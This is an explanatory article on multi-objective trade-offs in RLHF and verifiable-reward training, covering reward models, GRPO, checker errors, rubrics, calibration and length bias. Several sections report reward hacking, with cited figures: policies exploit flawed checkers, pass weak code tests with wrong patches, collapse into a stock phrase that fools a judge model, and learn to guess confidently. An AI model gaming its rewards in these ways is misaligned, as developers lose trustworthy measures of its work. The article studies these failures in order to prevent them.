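# Multi-objective trade-offs in reinforcement learning from human feedback

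## How does a language model learn from rankings or from automatic checks?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare several answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT in 2022. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the second model with an automatic check, such as comparing a final number with the known one or running a program's tests. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the two as separate stages of modern training, with RLHF used mostly for style and for preferences that are hard to write down, and RLVR for subjects where a program can check whether an answer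 is correct.

People want an answer to be correct, clear, safe, and short enough to read. These goals can conflict. An extra paragraph that makes an explanation clearer also makes it longer, and a refusal may be safe but useless. The training algorithm, however, usually takes a single number for each answer. Multi-objective work on RLHF is about how to combine several goals into that number, and what happens to the goals left out.

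### The training loop

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers in reinforcement learning call a rule that does this a policy.

The policy is already fluent when this training begins. Developers have trained it on a very large body of text and then, usually, on examples of good answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by hired labelers for this second step in training InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe most later work adapts. The policy then writes one or more responses to a prompt, sampling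 from its own probabilities. A scoring rule gives each response a number, the reward. An optimiser changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely, and the process repeats with the next batch of prompts.

Lambert reduces the update to a product of two things, which for whole responses reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

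Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the prompt, y for the response and π for the policy. The gradient term gives the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable. The factor Ψ measures how good y was. If Ψ is positive, the parameters move in that direction; if it is negative, they move the opposite way and y becomes less probable. The model learns from its own attempts, without being shown better answers, so training cannot directly reward a kind of response that the model never samples.

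The reward usually covers the response as a whole. An answer that is correct but rambling, with a slightly rude last line, gets a single number, which doesn't show how each part of the answer affected it.

### Reward minus drift

Training on reward alone tends to go wrong when the reward is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. The policy can drift a long way from the fluent model it started as and find responses that score well for bad reasons. Researchers call this reward hacking: raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. The standard precaution is to charge the policy for drifting. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the subject for statisticians, give the resulting formula, which in the more common notation is

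$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Piece by piece:

- x is a prompt, and ρ is the collection of prompts from which training draws.
- y is a response that the policy π writes to x.
- r(x, y) is the reward for that response.
- 𝔼 means an average, here over prompts and over the responses the policy would give.
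- π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage.
- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. To compute it, take log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and average over responses sampled from π. It is zero if the two models agree exactly.
- β sets the price of moving. The product of β and the divergence is the KL penalty.

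The policy that exactly optimizes the formula multiplies the reference model's odds between any two responses by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. If one response scores one point higher than another, the odds in its favour are multiplied by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Real training stops short of this optimum, but a small β still lets small differences in reward change the model a great deal.

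There is no agreed value for β. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 0.04 for its mathematics model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In the later work, it also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty was not measured against one fixed model throughout training. Some recent work, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits the penalty. Values of β are also hard to compare across projects because the effect of β depends on the size of the rewards.

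The penalty already creates a kind of trade-off between scoring well and staying close to the starting model. In experiments for *Tulu 3* (2024), researchers at Ai2, a non-profit institute, found that as they lowered β, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score across their whole set of benchmarks usually fell.

### From rankings to a reward model

In RLHF, the r in the formula comes from a reward model, which learns from comparisons and outputs one score for each response.

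People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect one or to score answers consistently out of a hundred. Ouyang and colleagues therefore showed a labeler between four and nine responses to one prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs. The order A, B, C, D, for example, gives six comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Nine answers give 36. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they kept every pair from a prompt in one batch element. This also took less computation, because the reward model needed to process each response only once.

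The reward model is itself a language model, minus the last layer that turns its internal state into next-token probabilities. In place of that layer sits a small one that outputs a single number. To connect the numbers to the comparisons, researchers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} \;=\; \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

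Suppose the reward model gives one response a 2 and another a 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first response about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores until the example answers that labelers had written averaged zero.

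Fitting the reward model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

with y_w the response that won and y_l the one that lost. In the case above, the loss is about 0.31 if the labeler did choose the first response and 1.31 if the labeler chose the second. Gradient steps that lower the average loss pull winners' scores up and losers' scores down, most strongly where the model was confidently wrong. A probability makes more sense here than a hard rule, since people disagree: the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. (That this matches the worked example is a coincidence.)

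Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and that it is good to check recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer, more polite and more hedged. The label records only the preference, so a reward model has to infer the reasons from thousands of such pairs.

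The judge can be a person or another language model. To train one of its reward models, DeepSeek-AI had one of its earlier models compare the responses. It ran each comparison four times with the two responses in random order, averaged the results, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner.

### From an automatic check to a reward

For some prompts there is no need to predict what people would prefer, because a program can test the answer. A verifiable reward is a reward that such a program computes. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3*, whose training formula is the one above with the reward model taken out and a checking function v put in:

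$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the response is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The Ai2 team set α to 10 after pilot runs, while most papers use 1. The rest of the loop can stay the same.

Suppose the answer to a school mathematics problem is 42, and the policy writes out its working and ends with "so the total is 42". The checking program ignores the working, compares the last number in the response with the stored answer and returns 1. If the response had ended in 41, it would have returned 0. The Ai2 researchers used this rule for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Competition problems need more care, since a correct answer may be a fraction or a formula that can be written in several ways. The usual definition of the reward, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), is 1 if the response is *equivalent*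 to the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so the reward depends heavily on the program that decides equivalence. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found that rule-based checkers were fragile when answers were matrices or piecewise functions.

Developers also have to decide how an automatic check finds the answer in the model's text. DeepSeek-AI required the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box. Models often didn't follow the requested format on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, so the Ai2 team wrote a more flexible extractor that tried three patterns. In evaluation, this change sometimes raised a reported score by as much as ten points.

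Code can be checked in much the same way. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The training system runs the policy's code on the list 3, 1, 2 and checks that it returns 2, then runs it on 5, 5, 4 and checks that it returns 4. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an all-or-nothing version of this reward, in which the program earns 1 if it passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. The second test settles whether a repeated 5 counts twice, which the prompt left open. A policy trained on this reward will learn to treat duplicates the way whoever wrote the tests did.

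Automatic checks can test the form of a response as well as whether its answer is correct. Of the roughly 30,000 prompts in the *Tulu 3* training set, about 15,000 included constraints on the form of the response, each with its own small function to check it.

### How a score becomes an update: the GRPO advantage

Raw rewards are a poor choice for Ψ. If every response to an easy question earns 1, each reward makes its response more likely without indicating which response was better. Ψ should instead be the advantage, which is how much better or worse a response scored than some baseline for its prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains another network to predict the baseline. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory.

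*DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. The advantage of response i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

Here r_i is the reward of response i, r̄ is the mean of the group's G rewards, and s is their standard deviation (the square root of their average squared distance from r̄).

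Take four responses to a mathematics problem, two correct and two wrong, with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. The advantages are +1 for both correct responses and −1 for both wrong ones. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 in place of G. The standard deviation is then 0.58 and the advantages come out at about ±0.87.)

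*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) contains the general result for rewards of 0 and 1. If a fraction p of the group is correct, the advantage is √((1−p)/p) for a correct response and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one. For a group of four:

| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

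A lone success on a hard problem gets a large positive advantage, and a lone failure on an easy one gets a large negative advantage. In the last row, all the rewards are equal, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, and the advantages become zero. The model then learns nothing from the reward on that prompt, however good or bad the four responses were.

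Because the method divides by the standard deviation, rewarding a correct answer with 10 instead of 1 does not change the advantages, since the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing either. The method therefore suits learned reward models, whose zero point is arbitrary, and *DeepSeekMath* used it with one. If a reward model scores four responses 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 1 and the advantages are about +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The response that scored 1 is pushed neither up nor down, but in another group the same score might have been the best or the worst.

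GRPO gives every token in a response that response's advantage, then updates the policy using PPO's clipping rule. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio of its new probability to its probability at the time of sampling. Once that ratio rises above 1 + ε for a rewarded token, or falls below 1 − ε for a penalised one, moving it further does not improve the objective. With ε at 0.2, a rewarded token that starts at a probability of 0.50 reaches this limit at 0.60, and the limit stays there until the policy generates new responses. DeepSeek-AI set ε to 10 in one stage of its training, which barely limits the update, and reported that lower values cut off the learning signal for many tokens. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, so it does not change the advantages.

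DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on example answers. Each step used 32 questions, with a group of 16 responses for each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

### Objectives, trade-offs and the Pareto front

In multi-objective work, an objective is one quality that training is meant to improve, such as correctness, brevity or harmlessness. (Papers on optimisation also use "the objective" for the whole formula that training maximises.) Two objectives trade off when getting more of one means accepting less of the other. Whether they do depends on which model one starts from, as four imaginary models illustrate. For these models, correctness is the percentage of test questions answered correctly, and brevity is a score out of 100 that is higher for shorter answers.

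| Model | Correctness | Brevity | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | Yes |
| B | 80 | 70 | Yes |
| C | 60 | 90 | Yes |
| D | 75 | 60 | No: B is better on both |

Model B dominates model D, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Choosing between A and B involves a trade-off, because gaining ten points of correctness means losing thirty points of brevity. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse, and here it consists of A, B and C.

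The front does not rank the models on it. A student checking homework might want A, someone reading on a phone between meetings might want C, and either choice is consistent with the table. The front can also change. A new model with 92 for correctness and 75 for brevity would dominate both A and B, leaving only C beside it on the front. So a claim that two qualities "trade off" applies only to the models built so far, and a poorly trained model like D can make a method seem to force a choice that better training would avoid.

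Ouyang and colleagues faced a conflict of this kind when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and labelers had to know whether helping the user or avoiding harm came first. While collecting training data, the team told them to put helpfulness first, since any other order required design decisions that the team preferred to leave for later. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the team "really" cared about. The reward model therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one used to grade the finished policy.

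## How do learned reward models and verifiable rewards compare?

GRPO can train on a reward model's score or on the result of an automatic check, but each presents a different difficulty. Liu and colleagues describe the difficulty with a reward model as estimating a hidden quality from noisy and conflicting judgements. An automatic check is usually less noisy, but correct responses may be so rare that the policy has trouble finding any.

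| | Learned reward model | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Predicted preference, with everything that swayed the raters mixed together | Whether the response passes one test |
| Where it applies | Any prompt for which people can compare responses | Prompts with a known answer, a test suite or a checkable format |
| Noise | Raters disagree, and the model must generalise from a limited sample | Unrecognised correct answers, wrong answer keys, incomplete tests |
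| Sparsity | Nearly every response gets a different score | All responses to a prompt often get the same score |
| Cost | Many comparisons, and a second large model to run during training | Answers or tests to write; the check itself is usually cheap |
| Comparable across prompts? | No | Yes, in that 1 always means "passed" |
| How a policy can exploit it | Features that raise the score without raising quality, such as length or formatting | A wrong response that the test accepts |

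Learned reward models can require far more data than verifiable rewards. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested an open reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, while their own training run with verifiable rewards needed stored answers to 5,584 mathematics problems. But those answers can't be used to judge tone, safety or helpfulness, which is why Liu and colleagues treat the two rewards as complements.

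### Errors that training can find

If a reward model overrates one response in a thousand by three points, someone who tests it on a random sample will hardly notice. But a policy samples many responses during training and eventually produces the overrated kind. The update makes that kind more common, so the next batch contains more of it. Training therefore amplifies the reward model's overestimates, and a low average error is little protection. The policy also drifts towards responses unlike any in the comparison data, where the reward model's predictions are least reliable.

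Comparing a response with a stored answer avoids this problem, because an answer of 41 doesn't match a key of 42 however confidently it is argued. But the programs that make the comparison have errors of their own. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of these checkers in *Checking the Checkers*. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the correct ones. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of the correct answers. Differences in notation cause many of these errors. In one audit, researchers rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of popular checkers. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites, and the most lenient accepted 95.2%.

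Test suites for code tend to err the other way and accept wrong programs. The function in the earlier example should return the second-largest number in a list, and it is tested on 3, 1, 2 and on 5, 5, 4. A function that returns the *last* number in the list passes both tests, so a policy that writes it gets a reward of 1.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured how often this happens in real training data. In a set of software repairs that developers had used to train a coding model, 19.4% of 873 attempts passed their tests with a patch that behaved differently from the correct fix on a case the bug report described. In another dataset, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 2.3% of the sampled attempts that had earned a reward were wrong fixes. Tests added to catch such patches also need checking. When language models wrote them, 61.9% of the added tests failed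 on the correct patch.

How much harm do such errors do? Gupta and Joshi conclude that their rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger them. Imagine a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, purely at random. A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the gap between them is 0.7 where a perfect checker would give 1. In general the gap is

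$$J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-},$$

with ρ⁺ the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. While J is positive, the average update still points the right way, only more weakly. In one study the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J just 0.2. The model Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on a 500-problem version of the MATH benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. (Not every model is so tolerant. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%.)

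Checker errors can do more damage when the policy can trigger them. In one arithmetic experiment, researchers made the checker accept any response that contained a particular word. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained with a sound checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it. Weak code tests have so far seemed less harmful. In one study, they inflated the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out tests.

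### Scores across prompts, and groups without a signal

The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, and the comparisons used to train the model don't force it to be the same for every prompt. A poem that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily a better response to its prompt than a proof that scores 1 is to its own. Applying the sigmoid function σ to a score also doesn't give a reliable probability that the response is correct. When Agnihotri and Kapoor tried this, the predicted probability was 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47.

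The problem does not show up in GRPO, because GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt. It reappears when developers use the raw score for something else, such as discarding every response below a fixed threshold.

A verifiable reward of 0 or 1 means the same thing on every prompt, but it provides no training signal when every response in a group gets the same score. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs, 57% of groups had eight correct responses or eight wrong ones, so every response in those groups had an advantage of zero. The starting model, Qwen3-1.7B, failed all eight attempts on 823 of the 5,584 training problems. A learned reward model would still have ranked those failures, which could help if it ranked near misses above hopeless attempts, but it could also reward a wrong answer for its neat layout.

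Agnihotri and Kapoor tried a compromise on the harder problems. Correct answers earned 1, and wrong answers earned up to 0.5, depending on how much of the reasoning came before the first error that a judge model found. The resulting policy scored 75.7% on the 500 MATH problems, and the policy trained with the answer key alone scored 75.3%, a difference well within the noise.

### Rubrics and judges

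Many tasks have no stored answer but do have parts that a reader could tick off. A rubric is a list of such parts, and a language model acting as judge decides which of them a response satisfies. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call this a middle ground between verifiable rewards and preference rankings. Their explicit version adds up the criteria:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

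Here c_j is 1 if the response satisfies criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is that criterion's weight. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches the key, the formula gives the ordinary RLVR reward. The team gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall 0.9.

A hypothetical rubric for a question about chest pain could reward a response for advising urgent care (essential), asking about current medication (important) and being short (optional). The weights add up to 2.0, and the essential criterion has half of that. A long response that only advises urgent care scores 0.5, and so does a short one that asks about medication but never mentions urgent care. The separate criteria are easy to inspect, but combining them into one score lets the two less important criteria make up for missing the essential one.

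Gunjal and colleagues also tried an implicit version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. It did better overall than fixed weights, which they found brittle, though easier to interpret. A generic list applied to every prompt, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several such rewards and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades responses against physicians' rubrics. The policy trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating scored 23.9%, and the score was 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer. Training with rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers gave 35.9%, but rubrics written without them gave only 32.0%, so much of the gain seems to come from the reference answers. The results also call for caution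 because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the main HealthBench results. In those results, the rubric reward beat the plain rating by up to 31% in relative terms, compared with up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key.

A policy can also learn to exploit a language-model judge, as it can a learned reward model. Gupta and Joshi report that, on the 500 MATH problems, one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. In one training run against a vulnerable judge, 94% of the policy's outputs came to consist of the same stock opening phrase, with no answer after it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that model-based checkers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers but easier to hack once a policy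 trained against them. A good score on a static test therefore doesn't show that a judge is safe to use as a reward.

Calibration may narrow the gap. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for the company that built the judge, adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers and then trained a policy on them without an answer key. Accuracy on the 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% using the key and 72.8% using random rewards. On problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge was overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% were correct, and the policy trained on it reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% using the key.

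Developers can use different kinds of reward for different tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which using verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise false steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss.

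### What a correctness check leaves out

Checking the final answer doesn't measure whether the model admits when it doesn't know, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy, which is called calibration. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A model that states 90% confidence on every question and gets 60% right has an error of 0.30.

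Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared models on factual questions. They counted the questions each model left unattempted, then compared accuracy and calibration on the questions that all the models in a family had attempted.

| Family | Model | Unattempted | Accuracy, shared | Calibration error, shared |
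|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (general assistant) | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek | R1 (reasoning, with RL) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | General assistant | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Supervised training on reasoning traces | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | The same, followed by RL | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |

In the DeepSeek rows, R1 was both more accurate and better calibrated than V3 on the shared questions, but R1 is not simply V3 with RL added, as Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thinking Out Loud*. That paper, which is also the source of the unattempted counts, has a cleaner comparison at 32B, where the RL model started from the supervised one. Supervised training on reasoning traces had already removed nearly all the abstentions, and RL removed only 13 more. At 14B, the count fell from 1,136 to 102 after supervised training and was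 103 after RL. RL alone therefore does not explain the lost abstentions, though it may have contributed indirectly, because the traces came from an intermediate version of R1.

Most of the roughly 2,400 extra answers at 32B must have been wrong, because supervised training raised accuracy only from 5.3% to 7.3% on SimpleQA and from 35.2% to 36.3% on FreshQA, the two question sets involved. The exact counts depend on how one decides whether a response is an attempt, so Tu and colleagues put more weight on the shared questions.

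The general assistants had been trained with RL for alignment, so such training can produce a model that declines to answer, though it doesn't guarantee this. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference.

In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, RL improved calibration on reasoning problems. For the 32B models on AIME, a mathematics competition, the calibration error was 0.752 for the general assistant, 0.240 after supervised training on traces and 0.183 after RL. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for Qwen3-8B, which they trained with GRPO on mathematics. They measured confidence mainly by the probability the model gave to its own response, which rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on the 2024 AIME problems.

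Whether calibration appears to worsen depends on the measure. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the ordinary calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Ma and colleagues regard this as a trivial effect of higher accuracy, since a model that is always nearly certain looks better calibrated the more often it is right. They therefore also report a "positive" error, restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (Their printed formula sums only some of the terms in the ordinary error, so the positive error should never be larger. The reported values are larger, which suggests that they averaged over the overconfident bins alone.) When they asked the model to state its confidence in words, both errors fell. Their evidence for worse calibration therefore comes from token probabilities on answers where the model was overconfident.

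The check can also miss failures to follow instructions. A response in the wrong language or at three times the requested length still earns 1 if its final answer matches. Tu and colleagues cite several studies in which training for long reasoning made models worse at following instructions. When developers do reward checkable constraints, models tend to overfit to the few kinds they trained on. IFBench, a benchmark with 58 unfamiliar constraints, reveals this overfitting, although its creators also found that RLVR improved precise instruction following. Tu and colleagues recommend adding a component for format or instruction following to the reward, or at least testing for these separately.

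### Why a 0/1 reward favours guessing

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and has a 10% chance of being right about an obscure date. Its expected reward is 0.1 if it answers and 0 if it writes "I don't know". Answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response on tests graded this way.

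With a binary correctness reward, GRPO pushes a model towards guessing because it sometimes penalises abstaining and never rewards it. If one response in a group of sixteen is a lucky guess, that response gets an advantage of about +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. An "I don't know" among the fifteen gets the same advantage as a confident wrong date. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero.

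One remedy is to reward abstention. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, the model should answer only when it has more than a 30% chance of being right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards considerably reduce wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

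*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives stated uncertainty a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. Declining every question would maximize this reward, so something else, perhaps a KL penalty or the end of training, must have kept the policy from doing so. The trained Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of questions on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

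### Rewarding accurate confidence

A payment for abstaining requires somebody to decide how sure is sure enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, leave that decision to the reader of the answer. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer y and a stated confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$R_{\text{RLCR}}=\mathbb{1}_{y\equiv y^*}-\big(q-\mathbb{1}_{y\equiv y^*}\big)^2.$$

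The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the answer matches the reference y* and 0 if it doesn't. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. At 90% confidence, the reward is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 for a correct answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 10% confidence, the reward for a wrong answer is only −0.01.

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

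$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when q equals p, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model earns 0.49 on average by stating 0.7 and 0.40 by stating 1.

A deliberately wrong answer with zero stated confidence earns 0, which is less than the p² earned by any real attempt. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score, another standard measure for forecasts, can reverse this ordering. An honest guess with a 20% chance of being right would then earn about −0.30, while the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded scores of the right kind avoid the problem.

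Under RLCR, a model still gets more reward for guessing than for not answering. A guess with a 10% chance of being correct, given with a stated confidence of 10%, gets an average reward of 0.01. But the reader can now see the low confidence and ignore the guess.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed.

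| | Starting model | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other benchmarks, accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other benchmarks, calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The RLVR column is what we would expect from a model that always states 100% confidence. With 63% of answers correct, such a model has a calibration error of exactly 0.37. The RLVR model's stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. This helps explain the conflicting findings about RLVR and calibration. RLVR lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA because accuracy rose, but on the other benchmarks accuracy hardly changed and the error increased.

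Training on mathematics gave similar results. Accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with RLVR, while calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with RLVR. On subjects outside the training data, though, RLCR was slightly less accurate than RLVR (50.9% against 52.5%). RLCR also made responses longer, because the model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. On HotpotQA it used 249 tokens per response, compared with 92 for RLVR. When the team told the trained model to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens per response and its calibration error was 0.09, still far below RLVR's.

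In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR so that the model gives several answers at once, each with its own confidence. For a patient with fever and a bloody cough, it might give tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On a dataset of medical diagnoses, this raised the average number of correct diagnoses per set of answers, but the first one listed was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single answer from ordinary RLCR.

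Ma and colleagues found that RLCR can reduce accuracy on hard problems. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME problems, against 40.0% for a GRPO-trained model that also had to state its confidence. That test has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. Across all five mathematics benchmarks, RLCR averaged 56.5% and this GRPO model averaged 57.4%, though RLCR scored higher on three. A GRPO model that did not have to state its confidence averaged 60.4%.

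They explain that with one combined reward, a correct solution with a badly chosen confidence gets a lower advantage, which GRPO applies to every token in the response, including the reasoning. In their alternative, the solution tokens receive an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence tokens receive one based only on calibration. This version averaged 60.8% on the five benchmarks, level with plain GRPO, with a calibration error of 0.128.

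## Why do learned reward models favour longer answers?

A reward model learns which answer people preferred but not why, so it can pick up any feature that winning answers tend to share. Length is an easy feature to pick up. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that always picking the longer answer would match 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the preferences in three public datasets, compared with 50% for random guessing. Longer answers may win because they contain more information. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also points out that raters find complex answers hard to evaluate. They may judge by length instead.

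The reward models trained on these datasets relied on length far more than such a slight imbalance would suggest. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was between 0.55 and 0.72, depending on the dataset. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.)

To find out why, the team tracked the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the higher score usually went to the longer answer, even when people had preferred the shorter one. A small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the preferred answer, may therefore have an outsized influence on the reward model.

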